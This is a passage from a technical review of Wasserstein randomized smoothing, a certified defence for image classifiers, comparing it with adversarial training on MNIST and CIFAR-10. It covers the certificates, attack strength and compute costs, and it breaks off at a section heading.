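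Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved what such a shift can do, using ideas from differential privacy, the theory of hiding one person's record in a database. Shifting Laplace noise by δ* changes its density at any point by a factor of at most exp(‖δ*‖₁/b). The probability of any label can therefore rise or fall by at most exp(√2ρ/σ). In the worst case the top label falls by this factor while a rival rises by it, so the top label is safe if it starts ahead by the square of the factor:

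(probability of the top label) ≥ exp(2√2ρ/σ) × (probability of any other label).

This is Levine and Feizi's theorem. In the four-pixel row, with σ = 0.2 and an attack at distance 0.3, the factor is exp(0.3/0.141), about 8.3, and its square is about 70. A label with 99% of the votes leads any other label by at least 99 to 1, which is more than 70 to 1, so the attack can't change it.

The theorem covers movements of any length, whereas the attacks in the earlier sections moved mass only within 5×5 windows. It also assumes normalised images, so if the classifier first scales every image to a mass of 1, the dimming that Hu and colleagues used can't change the label. Colour images need independent noise in each of the three channels. The guarantee then holds against attacks that keep each channel's total mass fixed, as the original attack does.

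### From votes to a radius

Bounding the probability of every label would take many samples. Levine and Feizi let p be the probability of the top label and assume the worst about the rest, that a single rival holds all of the remaining 1 − p. The condition becomes p ≥ exp(2√2ρ/σ)(1 − p), and solving it for ρ gives

ρ = (σ/(2√2)) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

This radius measures distance along rows and columns. Dividing it by √2 allows for diagonal steps and gives a guarantee in Wong and colleagues' straight-line distance:

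certified radius = (σ/4) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0115. For an attack that moves mass only along rows or only along columns, the correction is unnecessary and the true guarantee is √2 times larger.

To estimate p, Levine and Feizi follow the sampling procedure of Cohen and colleagues. They use 1,000 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on p with 95% confidence. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound on p is 0.9997, which limits the radius to about 2.03σ.

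### Training the base classifier

A network trained only on clean images usually misclassifies noisy ones, so its votes are unreliable. For ℓ1 smoothing on CIFAR-10 pixels, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 10.6% without training on noisy images and 55.7% with it, both using Lecuyer and colleagues' bound.

Levine and Feizi train on noisy images from the start, drawing the flow noise from the same distribution that they use for voting. Each image appears once per pass through the data, with a single draw of noise that is shared across its batch of 128 to save computation. They use the ordinary classification loss and run no attack during training. They take their network designs from Wong and colleagues. Training on MNIST lasts 200 passes. For CIFAR-10, the paper lists 200 passes but also a learning-rate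 schedule that continues to 400, so the length of training is unclear. The CIFAR-10 training also uses random crops and mirror images.

### Why flow noise beats pixel noise

There is a simpler way to get a Wasserstein certificate. The ℓ1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance, ‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ 2W(x, x′), so a defender can add Laplace noise to the pixels, certify an ℓ1 radius and halve it. The result is

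certified radius = (σ/(4√2)) · ln(p/(1 − p)).

This radius needs no correction for diagonal steps, because the inequality also holds for straight-line distance. For the same noise level and votes, it is smaller than the radius from flow noise by a factor of √2.

The two kinds of noise also affect the base classifier's votes differently. Suppose the classifier relies on the total brightness of a patch of k×k pixels, which might show whether a pen stroke passes through that part of the image. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to the total, with a combined variance of k²σ². Flow noise between two pixels inside the patch adds to one the same amount it subtracts from the other, so the total doesn't change. Only flow across the 4k pixel borders at the patch's edge changes the total, so the variance is 4kσ². For a 10×10 patch, that is 40σ² instead of 100σ².

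The two variances are equal at k = 4, and flow noise has the larger variance on smaller patches. A single pixel that is not on the image's edge receives flow noise from four borders, which gives it a variance of 4σ², compared with σ² when noise is added directly to pixels. But flow noise tends to push neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so a convolutional network can remove most of it by averaging over a region.

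One white pixel holds about 1% of a digit's mass, so at σ = 0.01 the flow noise on a typical pixel has a standard deviation of about twice the range from black to white. The base classifier still labels 95% of single noisy copies correctly, compared with 89% under pixel noise of the same σ, even though each pixel is then only half as noisy.

### The certificates

Levine and Feizi report the median certified radius, the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a correct and certified label. The next table compares the two kinds of noise on MNIST. Base accuracy is the base classifier's accuracy on single noisy copies, and smoothed accuracy is the vote's accuracy on unperturbed images.

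| σ | Flow noise: base accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Median radius | Pixel noise: base accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.9% | 98.7% | 0.0101 | 97.5% | 98.9% | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 95.0% | 98.0% | 0.0132 | 89.3% | 97.4% | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 79.7% | 94.0% | 0.0095 | 67.1% | 91.1% | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 43.7% | 74.2% | 0 | 33.8% | 61.4% | 0 |

The best median certified radius with flow noise is 0.0132, about twice the best with pixel noise. At σ = 0.01 the ratio is 2.5. A factor of √2 comes from the formula, and the rest comes from clearer votes. The medians imply that the image with the median radius has a vote share of at least 99.5% under flow noise and at least 95% under pixel noise.

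More noise increases the radius, which is multiplied by σ, but also makes the votes less certain, and above σ = 0.01 the loss of certainty outweighs the gain. At σ = 0.005, the reported median of 0.0101 equals 2.03σ, the largest radius that the number of samples allows, so the vote was unanimous or nearly so for at least half of the images. More samples would raise this median.

A radius of 0.0132 allows about 1.3 white pixels' worth of ink to move by one pixel, which is a small change to a digit. Wong and colleagues compared their networks at a much larger radius of 1.0.

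On CIFAR-10 the radii are smaller still:

| σ | Base accuracy | Smoothed accuracy | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| 0.0001 | 82.1% | 83.4% | 0.000179 |
| 0.0002 | 75.5% | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| 0.0005 | 65.1% | 68.8% | 0.000209 |
| 0.001 | 57.0% | 61.7% | 0.000127 |

The best median, 0.000223, is about a sixtieth of the best on MNIST. Much of the gap comes from normalisation. A half-grey colour picture has about 15 times the total brightness of a digit, so the same physical change is about a fifteenth as large relative to that total. The remaining factor of four presumably reflects a harder classification task. For a half-grey colour picture, the certificate covers an attack that moves about a third of one colour value's full range by one pixel.

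### A tighter bound for the same noise

The proof above is wasteful. It lets the top label lose the full factor while its rival gains the full factor, but the probabilities must still add up to 1. It is enough that all the other labels together stay below one half. They start with 1 − p and can grow by at most exp(ρ/b), so the label is safe as long as (1 − p)·exp(ρ/b) < ½, which gives

ρ = b · ln(1/(2(1 − p))).

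Teng and colleagues published this ℓ1 radius in 2019, and *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the same bound through an optimisation argument. In the four-pixel example with σ = 0.2, the original condition requires a vote share of 98.6% to withstand the attack at distance 0.3, while the tighter one requires 94%.

The tighter bound applies unchanged to flows, because it assumes only that the noise is additive and Laplace and that the attacker shifts its centre. After the correction for diagonal steps, the radius is (σ/2)·ln(1/(2(1 − p))). The gain over the original formula grows from nothing at p = ½ towards a factor of two as p approaches 1.

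The effect can be estimated from Levine and Feizi's tables. Both formulas give a larger radius as p increases, so the same image stays at the median, and its vote share can be calculated from the published radius. By this report's calculation, which no experiment has checked, the best median radius rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST, a factor of 1.7, and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. The best noise levels stay the same, and the change requires no new training or samples.

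The correction also reduces the advantage of the certificate that Wegel and colleagues computed without smoothing. They compared it with a smoothed classifier whose base accuracy was about 98%, which matches σ = 0.005. At that σ, the tighter formula multiplies the median by 1.8, so their fourfold advantage would fall to a little over twofold.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) lists Teng and colleagues' radius as tight, so vote shares alone can't prove a larger one for an arbitrary function of the noisy input. On a grid of pixels, a somewhat larger radius may still be provable, because the base classifier isn't an arbitrary function of the flows. It receives only the image, and many flow plans produce the same image.

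### Other kinds of noise

Yang and colleagues found that other noise works better than Laplace noise against ℓ1 attacks. They argue from geometry that the density should be constant on the surfaces of cubes, as it is for noise drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. This noise gives a certified ℓ1 radius of 2λ(p − ½). With uniform noise on CIFAR-10 pixels, they certified 43% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 2.0, compared with 16% for Laplace noise under Teng and colleagues' bound.

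Uniform noise is additive, so its proof also holds for flows. With λ = √3·σ and the correction for diagonal steps, the radius is √6·σ(p − ½), where p is the vote share. This is at most 1.22σ, while Laplace noise with the tighter bound gives 2.3σ for the median digit at σ = 0.01. Uniform noise gives a larger radius only when the vote share is below about 94%, so it is more useful when the noise is heavier and the votes are less certain.

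It is unclear whether uniform noise would help in practice. If the votes were the same as under Laplace noise of equal σ, the best medians at Levine and Feizi's noise levels would be about 0.018 on MNIST, which is worse than 0.023, and 0.00042 on CIFAR-10, which is slightly better than 0.00038. Uniform noise on pixels also has sharp limits, so an extreme noisy value gives some information about the original pixel. This advantage may not carry over to the flow domain, where four noise terms add up at each pixel and blur those limits.

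In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) replace added noise with random cuts. They cut the range of each pixel value at a random point and give the base classifier the midpoint of the piece that contains the value. Two images produce different inputs only when a cut falls between their values at some pixel. The chance of that is at most ‖x − x′‖₁/(2λ), where λ now sets how far apart the cuts are. The cuts don't have to be independent, so one random number can determine them all. Since stored images have only 256 brightness levels, the defender can try every possible outcome and compute the vote exactly.

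This cutting method doesn't extend to flows on a grid. The flow proof works because adding noise to any of the plans for an image gives the same distribution of noisy images. Cutting acts on the flow values themselves, so the defender would have to choose one plan for each image, and similar images might get very different plans. A single row has only one plan, made of running totals between 0 and 1, so the method should work there.

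A defender can still use it on pixels by halving the radius. A picture at half brightness has pixel values that sum to 1,536, so an ℓ1 radius of R becomes a Wasserstein radius of R/3,072. In the next table, the CIFAR-10 figures that come from pixel noise use this conversion, and the rows with Teng and colleagues' bound on flows use the calculation above. These are all estimates because real pictures vary in brightness.

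| Noise | MNIST, median radius | CIFAR-10, median radius |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace on flows, original bound | 0.0132 | 0.00022 |
| Laplace on flows, Teng and colleagues' bound | 0.023 | 0.00038 |
| Laplace on pixels, original bound | 0.0062 | not reported |
| Laplace on pixels, Teng and colleagues' bound | 0.011 | 0.00024 |
| Uniform on pixels | not reported | 0.0005 |
| Random cuts on pixels | not reported | 0.00065 |

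On CIFAR-10, the random cuts give a radius about three times the one published for flow noise, although the proof for random cuts does not use the distance that mass moves. The random-cut classifier with this radius has a clean accuracy of 68%, compared with 77.6% for the flow-noise classifier. At a nearly equal clean accuracy of 77.9%, the random cuts still certify 63% of images at a converted radius of about 0.00033. Flow noise with the original bound certifies fewer than half of images at that radius.

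Smoothing flows works better than smoothing pixels when both use the same noise and bound. With Laplace noise and Teng and colleagues' bound, flows do about twice as well on MNIST and about 1.6 times as well on CIFAR-10, though the CIFAR-10 results come from different experiments. Pixel smoothing overtakes flow smoothing because researchers kept improving ℓ1 smoothing for pixels, and the random cuts have no equivalent for flows on a grid.

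Converting an ℓ1 certificate on pixels into a Wasserstein one also works less well for larger images. The conversion divides the ℓ1 radius by the image's total brightness, which grows with the number of pixels. Yang and colleagues proved that vote shares alone can't certify useful accuracy at ℓ1 radii that grow in the same way. Using uniform noise, they certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 1.0. For a 224×224 photograph with an average brightness of half the maximum, this converts to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.000007.

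*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports certifying 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0, compared with 7.1% for Teng and colleagues' bound. Its method computes the noise's effect from a linear approximation of the network around each image. Unless the calculation also bounds the error of that approximation, these figures aren't guarantees in the same sense as the theorem above, and converting them into Wasserstein radii would be premature.

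### A test on heart recordings

One-dimensional signals should suit Wasserstein smoothing best, since each signal has a single flow plan and no diagonal steps to correct for. Wang, Xiong and Lou (*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, 2023) tried smoothing on electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Their attack moves the signal's mass along the time axis. It fooled some of their networks on every recording in one dataset, and succeeded 62% and 74% of the time on two others.

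Smoothing helped only a little when Wang and colleagues tested it on recordings that had already fooled a network. They classified each recording again by averaging over 100 copies with flow noise of σ = 0.1. This restored some correct labels when the attack was small. Beyond a distance of about 0.06, the gain was limited and stopped changing, although the altered recordings still looked much like the originals. For attacks that could also change single values by more, the gain was very small at every distance.

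In a separate test with σ = 0.01, certified accuracy was 100% for radii below 0.01, then fell until the radius reached about 0.1. The figures for radii above about 0.012 are doubtful, because certifying them requires treating the average over the 100 sampled copies as exact. Even if all the copies agree, the 95% confidence lower bound on p is only 0.97, which certifies a radius of about 0.012.

The weak results may also be partly due to how Wang and colleagues applied the method. In describing the defence, they don't mention training the networks on noisy signals, and training with noise made a fivefold difference to certified accuracy in the CIFAR-10 figures above. Their attack also has no step that keeps the signal's total fixed, so some of the altered recordings may lie outside the set that the theorem covers.

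## Does adversarial training beat smoothing for large perturbations, and why?

Adversarial training did better at large radii when Levine and Feizi ran Wong and colleagues' attack on both defences in 2019. That attack turned out a year later to be weak. Adversarial training had also used the same approximate projection as the attack, while smoothing had not. The ranking may therefore not hold under a stronger attack, and there is good reason to expect a different order on MNIST.

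### Attacking a classifier that votes

Levine and Feizi used the published weights of the standard and adversarially trained networks and kept the attack's original settings. Their own base classifiers have the same architecture, so network design doesn't affect the comparison. For smoothing they used σ = 0.01 on MNIST and σ = 0.0002 on CIFAR-10, the noise levels that gave the largest median certified radii. They tested all the defences on a random sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so each accuracy has a margin of error of two or three percentage points.

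A smoothed classifier is hard to attack with PGD because its vote over noisy copies of the image has no useful gradient. A tiny change to the image usually leaves every copy's label the same, so the vote count stays constant until a label changes. Levine and Feizi therefore attacked a softer version of the classifier, which averages the probabilities that the base classifier gives each label. They estimated the gradient of this average from 128 noisy copies at each step, using the method from Salman and colleagues' 2019 paper *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*.

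The soft version can give a different label from the vote. Suppose there are two labels and three noisy copies, and the base classifier gives the correct label probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0. The correct label wins the vote by two to one, but its average probability is only 0.4. The attack has then fooled the soft classifier but not the one that votes, and the gradient it follows may no longer point towards changes that would flip another vote.

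Averaging over 128 copies also leaves some error in the gradient, about an eleventh of the variation between single copies. The original attack uses only the gradient's sign for each step, so pixels that hardly affect the loss move in nearly random directions, which probably wastes part of the attacker's budget. Hu and colleagues gained a lot on ordinary networks by using the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the gain on a smoothed classifier could be larger.

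Other choices in the test put smoothing at a disadvantage. After every PGD step, Levine and Feizi classified the current image by a vote over 10,000 noisy copies, and they ended the attack as soon as the vote was wrong. They also counted it as an error when the classifier abstained because it could not separate the top two labels with 95% confidence. This happened on 0.19% of unperturbed MNIST digits and 0.66% of CIFAR-10 images at the chosen noise levels.

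Because the votes are random, holding up to 200 of them per digit gives the classifier many chances to fail. This matters only when the contest is close. If the correct label would get 52% in the long run and a single rival 48%, the classifier abstains in about 2% of votes, so at least one abstention in 200 votes is almost certain. At 53% to 47%, the chance of at least one abstention in 200 votes is about 0.5%.

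Levine and Feizi conclude that their figures are a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's true accuracy under attack, but this holds only for this particular attack. Repeated voting slightly understates the classifier's accuracy on the images this attack finds, but a better search could find adversarial images that it misses.

### Where the two defences change places

On MNIST, smoothing did better against small perturbations and adversarial training did better against large ones. Levine and Feizi plot the results but don't say in the text where the curves cross. They report that the median radius at which the attack beats the smoothed classifier is two orders of magnitude larger than the median certified radius of 0.0132, which makes it roughly 1.3. When Hu and colleagues reran the same attack on the adversarially trained network, it kept 71% accuracy at a radius of 1.28. Adversarial training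 is therefore well ahead by that point, and the curves must cross at a smaller radius.

Even the smallest perturbations in this comparison are larger than smoothing can certify for most images. With the original settings, the attack on MNIST starts at a radius of 0.3, about 15 times the largest radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 0.01. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.001, more than four times the median certified radius. The comparison therefore measures only how smoothing performs as an unproven defence.

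Part of smoothing's early lead on MNIST comes from its higher accuracy before any attack, which is 98.0% compared with 96.95% for the adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training has the higher clean accuracy, at 80.7% compared with 77.6% for smoothing. Levine and Feizi found that smoothing was far more robust than the standard CIFAR-10 network but less robust than the adversarially trained one.

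The noise level matters for that result. The smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier has a clean accuracy of 83.4% at σ = 0.0001 and 87.0% at σ = 0.00005. At either level, smoothing would have started ahead, and the curves might have crossed as they did on MNIST. Levine and Feizi chose the σ that gave the best certificate, which isn't necessarily the one that best resists an attack. They didn't run the attack at other noise levels.

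Smoothing also beat the binarised and ℓ∞-certified MNIST networks at every radius. The comparison with the ℓ∞-certified network is fairer than the one with adversarial training, because neither the smoothed nor the certified network had trained against projected Sinkhorn. The ℓ∞-certified network kept 48% accuracy at a radius of 1.0, so the smoothed classifier must have kept at least about that much. Levine and Feizi left the ℓ∞-certified network out of their CIFAR-10 comparison because they had no code for it.

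### A large certificate needs too much noise

One explanation for the ranking is that smoothing needs more noise to protect against larger perturbations, and noise reduces accuracy. For certificates, this effect can be calculated from the published figures.

With 10,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can't exceed 2.03σ, even if the vote is unanimous. By this report's arithmetic, the noise levels that Levine and Feizi tested on MNIST have these limits:

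| σ | Largest radius the votes could certify | Smoothed accuracy | Base accuracy on single noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 74.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 49.4% | 30.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 31.8% | 25.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 22.6% | 22.7% |

Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires σ of at least 0.25. At that level, the noise on a typical pixel has a standard deviation of about 50 times the range from black to white. Accuracy has already fallen to 31.8% at σ = 0.2.

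The share of digits with such a certificate would be lower still. Base accuracy equals the average share of votes for the correct label, so if it is 25%, at most about a quarter of the digits can have nearly unanimous votes for the correct label. Raising σ to 0.5 lowers the vote share needed to certify a radius of 0.5 to 98.2%, but the average share is then only 22.7%. With Levine and Feizi's training, at most about a quarter of digits could therefore be certified at a radius where the original attack fools the standard network on half of them.

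Taking more samples hardly helps. A hundred times as many would raise the limit on the certified radius from 2.03σ to 3.18σ. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.01, the defender would need about 10⁸⁷ noisy copies of each digit, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label. The tighter bound of Teng and colleagues raises the limit to 3.7σ with the original 10,000 samples. A radius of 0.5 then requires σ = 0.135, but base accuracy is already down to 30.3% at σ = 0.1.

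The shortfall is greater on CIFAR-10. Certifying a radius of 0.1, at which Wong and colleagues compared their networks, would take a σ of about 0.05. Levine and Feizi tested σ only up to 0.001, where the smoothed accuracy was already 61.7%.

Similar ceilings exist outside the Wasserstein setting. Yang and colleagues proved that vote shares can certify an ℓ1 or ℓ2 radius only up to a cap that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions d. For ℓ∞ the cap shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so it is seven times smaller for a 224×224 photograph than for a 32×32 picture. Adversarial training has no such ceiling because it doesn't certify a radius. Hu and colleagues remark that certified defences often do worse in attack tests than defences without a proof, and the comparison on Wasserstein balls fits that pattern.

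### The ceiling doesn't apply to attacks

This arithmetic doesn't limit adversarial accuracy. At σ = 0.01, the smoothed MNIST classifier can't certify any radius beyond 0.020, yet it still classified about half the digits correctly under attack at a radius about 65 times as large. A certificate has to hold for the worst base classifier that could have produced the same votes, and a trained network is presumably much more robust than that.

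Noise limits adversarial accuracy indirectly, because a classifier can't do better under attack than it does on clean images. Wong and colleagues reported 86% adversarial accuracy for the adversarially trained MNIST network at a radius of 1.0. A smoothed classifier with σ = 0.05 can't match this, since it gets only 74.2% of clean digits right. At σ = 0.02 it gets 94.0% right, which leaves room to match or exceed 86%. We don't know whether twice the noise would have closed the gap at large radii, but one more run of the attack could have settled this.

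### Random changes and chosen ones

The other explanation is that adversarial training trains the network on perturbations an attacker has chosen, at nominal radii of up to 2.1 on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10, while smoothing trains its base classifier only on random perturbations.

The random perturbations used in smoothing are much larger than the adversarial ones. At σ = 0.01, the noise on each of a digit's 1,512 pixel borders has an average size of 0.0071, for a total flow of about 10.7. Some of this flow goes in circles and cancels out, so the true Wasserstein distance is lower, but it is still at least half the ℓ1 change in the pixels, which averages about 11.9. A noisy training copy is therefore between 6 and 11 from the original, about three to five times the largest radius in adversarial training.

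The flows in the noise have no common direction. To slide a digit one pixel to the right, an attacker moves the ink of roughly 100 white pixels across 100 borders, at a Wasserstein distance of 1.0. The flow across each border is about 0.01, no larger than ordinary noise. But noise would have to point right at all 100 borders at once, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10³⁰. Training on noise teaches a network to ignore unrelated flows, but it includes almost no examples of small flows that all push the image towards the same wrong label.

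This is a reasonable account of why adversarial training does better, but it's largely an inference. Levine and Feizi's experiments show which of the two defences does better under one attack, and how accuracy falls as noise increases. They don't isolate the effect of training with chosen perturbations, which would require changing only the training examples of a smoothed classifier.

The size of the training radius may also matter less than it seems. Wu and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, and Wong and colleagues trained one at radii up to 2.1. Under the original attack, projected Sinkhorn, at a radius of 0.5, Wu and colleagues' network did slightly better. The nominal radii are misleading, because the attack produced images at an average distance of only 0.11, well within the 0.3 used to train that network.

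Some of adversarial training's lead over smoothing may also come from familiarity with the attack. Hu and colleagues suspected that Wong and colleagues' networks had overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, whereas the smoothed classifier had no chance to adapt to it.

### Training a smoothed classifier on attacks

Levine and Feizi suggested combining the two defences as the next step. Salman and colleagues had already proposed adversarial training for smoothed classifiers, and the same idea could work with flow noise.

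For each training image, the defender runs PGD against the current smoothed classifier, using the same kind of averaged gradient as in the test above. The defender then adds fresh flow noise to the resulting image and trains the base classifier to label the noisy copies correctly. At test time, the classifier still votes over noisy copies, and the certificate is still valid because its proof does not depend on how the base classifier was trained.

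The attack must target the overall vote, not each noisy copy separately. Suppose the base classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.01 on another, so the second copy is already misclassified. If the attacker maximises the average of the two losses, where each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, pushing the second probability down to 0.001 raises the average from 2.36 to 3.51 without changing any vote. If the attacker instead averages the probabilities before taking the negative logarithm, the same push raises the loss only from 0.79 to 0.80. The attacker then gains more by working on the first copy, which is still classified correctly.

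This training could address the weakness described above, since it would expose the base classifier to perturbations with a common direction as well as random noise. It would probably raise adversarial accuracy at large radii, which is why Levine and Feizi proposed it.

The certificates have less room to improve. At σ = 0.01, the median certified radius on MNIST is 0.0132 and the ceiling is 0.020, so even perfect training would improve the median by a factor of only about 1.5. On CIFAR-10, at σ = 0.0002, the factor is about 1.8. Larger gains would require a base classifier that stays accurate under much heavier noise. Training on attacks may help somewhat, but a radius of 0.5 on MNIST would need 25 times the current noise.

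Levine and Feizi warned that the computation could be heavy, because the Wasserstein attack and this kind of training each require a lot of it. A brief search found nobody who has tried the combination for Wasserstein balls. A training attack other than projected Sinkhorn would be safer, because the smoothed classifier could overfit to projected Sinkhorn, as the ordinary network seems to have done.

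### What a stronger attack would probably change

A brief search also found no test of the smoothed classifier against either of the stronger 2020 attacks. Those attacks affected the other networks enough to put the MNIST ranking in doubt.

Under an attack that uses exact projection, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Wong and colleagues was less accurate than the standard network, with only 1.1% accuracy at a radius of 0.1. The smoothed classifier would beat it at that radius if it classified more than 1.1% of the digits correctly.

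It would probably manage that, but its score could still fall a long way, because noise seems to hide some attacks better than others. The attacker shifts the centre of the noise by some flow plan. A classifier that combines evidence from many borders can detect this shift roughly in proportion to its ℓ2 length divided by σ, since independent noise partly cancels in a sum while a consistent shift adds up. With an attack budget of 0.3 and σ = 0.01, a shift spread evenly over 300 borders has an ℓ2 length of 0.017, or 1.7σ. If the same budget is concentrated on 30 borders, with one white pixel's worth of ink crossing each, the length is 0.055, or 5.5σ.

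Projected Sinkhorn tends to spread its changes out, while exact projection tends to concentrate them. The 2019 test may therefore have used the kind of attack that flow noise resists best. This calculation is rough, and a real network won't use all the evidence that reaches it. Still, it suggests that the original attack made both defences look stronger than they are.

On CIFAR-10, the original ranking seems more likely to hold. The smoothed classifier's clean accuracy is only 77.6%. Under exact projection at a radius of 0.001, it could lose about five percentage points and still match Wong and colleagues' network, but it would have to lose less than one to match Wu and colleagues' network. Using less noise would raise its clean accuracy but reduce its protection.

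The answer also depends on whether the question is about adversarial training as a method or about one pair of trained networks. Wu and colleagues' MNIST network held up far better under exact projection than the network that beat smoothing in 2019, so smoothing may well lose to it even if it now beats the 2019 network.

A tester could settle this with an existing attack, because exact projection needs only the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and the average over 128 noisy copies already provides an estimate of that gradient. The tester would have to enforce the white limit properly, though. Hu and colleagues point out that Levine and Feizi's test used the same clipping as the original attack, which can push a stronger attack's images over the budget.

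### The hundredfold gap

Levine and Feizi called for better certificates and more effective attacks because the median radius of a successful attack was a hundred times the median certified radius. Progress on either would narrow this gap, and the figures from 2020 give a rough idea of how much.

Under projected Sinkhorn, the standard MNIST network's accuracy was 59.1% at a radius of 0.4 and 40.1% at 0.5, so its median radius was about 0.45. Under exact projection, the median was about 0.13, smaller by a factor of 3.5. If the smoothed classifier's median of roughly 1.3 fell by the same factor, it would be 0.37, and the gap would shrink from a hundredfold to about 28-fold. The tighter certificate of Teng and colleagues, with an estimated median of 0.023, would reduce the gap further to about 16-fold.

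The result for Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network is less encouraging. Its median radius was above 1.28 under the original attack but below 0.1 under exact projection. If the smoothed classifier's median fell by a similar factor, it would be less than eight times the published certificate and less than five times the tighter one. Much of the apparent robustness beyond the certificate would then be due to the attack failing to find adversarial images that existed.

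## What does each approach cost to train, run and test?

Adversarial training is slow, but the resulting network runs quickly. A network used for smoothing trains almost as quickly as an ordinary one, but smoothing needs thousands of evaluations to label a single image.

A forward pass runs one image through the network once. Computing a gradient takes a forward and a backward pass, together about as long as three forward passes. The table lists the work for one image at the settings that Wong et al. and Levine and Feizi used. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

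| Task | Adversarial training | Wasserstein smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training, per epoch | Up to 50 attack steps, each with one gradient and one projection, then one gradient to train on the result | One gradient, on one noisy copy |
| Prediction | 1 forward pass | 10,000 forward passes |
| Certification | Not available | 11,000 forward passes |
| Test attack | Up to 200 steps on MNIST or 400 on CIFAR-10, each with one gradient and one projection | The same number of steps, each with 128 gradients, one projection and a vote of 10,000 forward passes |

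### Hours of projection

Limiting transport plans to local k×k windows reduces the work in one round of projected Sinkhorn from O(n²) to O(nk²), where n is the number of pixels. With 5×5 windows, the work falls by a factor of 41 for one channel of a CIFAR-10 picture and about 2,000 for a 224×224 photograph. Full transport plans for the photograph's three channels would have 7.6 billion entries and take up 30 gigabytes.

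Even with the windows, projections take hours. Wong and colleagues report that a round takes 0.02 seconds for 100 CIFAR-10 pictures on a Titan X graphics card, and that a projection takes 30 to 40 rounds. From these figures, the time for one epoch is:

- one projection: 30–40 rounds × 0.02 seconds = 0.6–0.8 seconds
- one batch of 100 pictures: 50 PGD steps × 0.6–0.8 seconds = 30–40 seconds
- one epoch: 500 batches × 30–40 seconds = 4.2–5.6 hours

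They trained on batches of 128, so each epoch needs only 391 batches. If the card handles 128 pictures as quickly as 100, the epoch takes 3.3 to 4.3 hours. Harder projections could take longer, since Wong and colleagues' released code allows up to 50 rounds by default. If every projection used all 50, an epoch with batches of 100 would take 6.9 hours.

These times assume that every picture goes through all 50 steps, but the attack stops once the network mislabels the picture. This should save a lot of time early in training and less as the network improves. The finished network kept 76% accuracy at a radius of 0.1, which the training attack reaches after about 30 steps, so pictures would still go through at least 23 steps on average. The times also exclude computing the gradients.

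Hu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs. At 4.2 to 5.6 hours per epoch, that would take 35 to 46 days on one card. To save time, they stopped each projection earlier in training than in tests, allowing the image's total mass to be off by up to 10% instead of 1%.

### Faster projections

Adding Hu and colleagues' white limit to the original attack raised its running time on a standard MNIST network from 34 to 78 minutes on a P100 card. They cut this to 38 minutes by starting each projection from the multipliers from the previous PGD step instead of from fixed values. Successive images in an attack are similar, so their multipliers probably are too. Their stronger gradient step didn't increase the running time.

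The original attack took about 0.2 seconds per digit and succeeded at an average radius of 0.443. Its usual schedule reaches that radius after 40 to 50 steps, so each step took about 5 milliseconds per digit. This is consistent with the estimate of 6 to 8 milliseconds per picture on CIFAR-10.

Wu and colleagues' exact projection is faster and more accurate than projected Sinkhorn. It takes about 15 rounds, while projected Sinkhorn at its original settings takes 33 on CIFAR-10 and 80 to 92 on MNIST. With better tuning, projected Sinkhorn takes 79 rounds on CIFAR-10.

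Each round is also faster, although the exact method has to sort the entries in each row, which raises the work to O(nk² log k). On a P100 GPU, its rounds took a fifth to a seventh as long as those of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about half as long on ImageNet. Frank–Wolfe avoids the sorting, and its rounds were two to three times faster than the exact method's.

Evaluating the Lambert W function for every pixel can explain only part of the difference in speed. Wu and colleagues suggest that this step makes projected Sinkhorn slow, but they measured it at 26% to 32% of a round, so removing it would make a round at most 1.5 times faster. The rest of the difference may come from the eight operations on the cost matrix in each round, or from how the two programs use the graphics card.

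They don't report training times, but their ratios and the 0.02 seconds per round above give a rough estimate for CIFAR-10. The steps for exact projection are assumed, because they trained only with Frank–Wolfe.

| Training attack | Steps | Rounds per step | Estimated time per epoch, without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | 50 | 33 | 4.6 hours |
| Exact projection | 50 | 15 | 18–25 minutes |
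| Frank–Wolfe | 30 | 15 | 4–8 minutes |

The estimate combines timings from two different GPUs, and the ratios depend on the GPU. On an RTX 2080 Ti, a round of projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster than a round of exact projection on ImageNet, but still slower on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

With Frank–Wolfe, computing the gradients probably takes longer than the transport calculations. Training with 30 steps needs 31 gradients per image per epoch, compared with one in ordinary training. Adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations also needs 31 for 30 steps, so Frank–Wolfe removes most of the extra computation of using a Wasserstein ball. It also worked well with a standard step-size schedule, whereas Wu and colleagues had to tune the step size for PGD.

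### Ten thousand copies for one label

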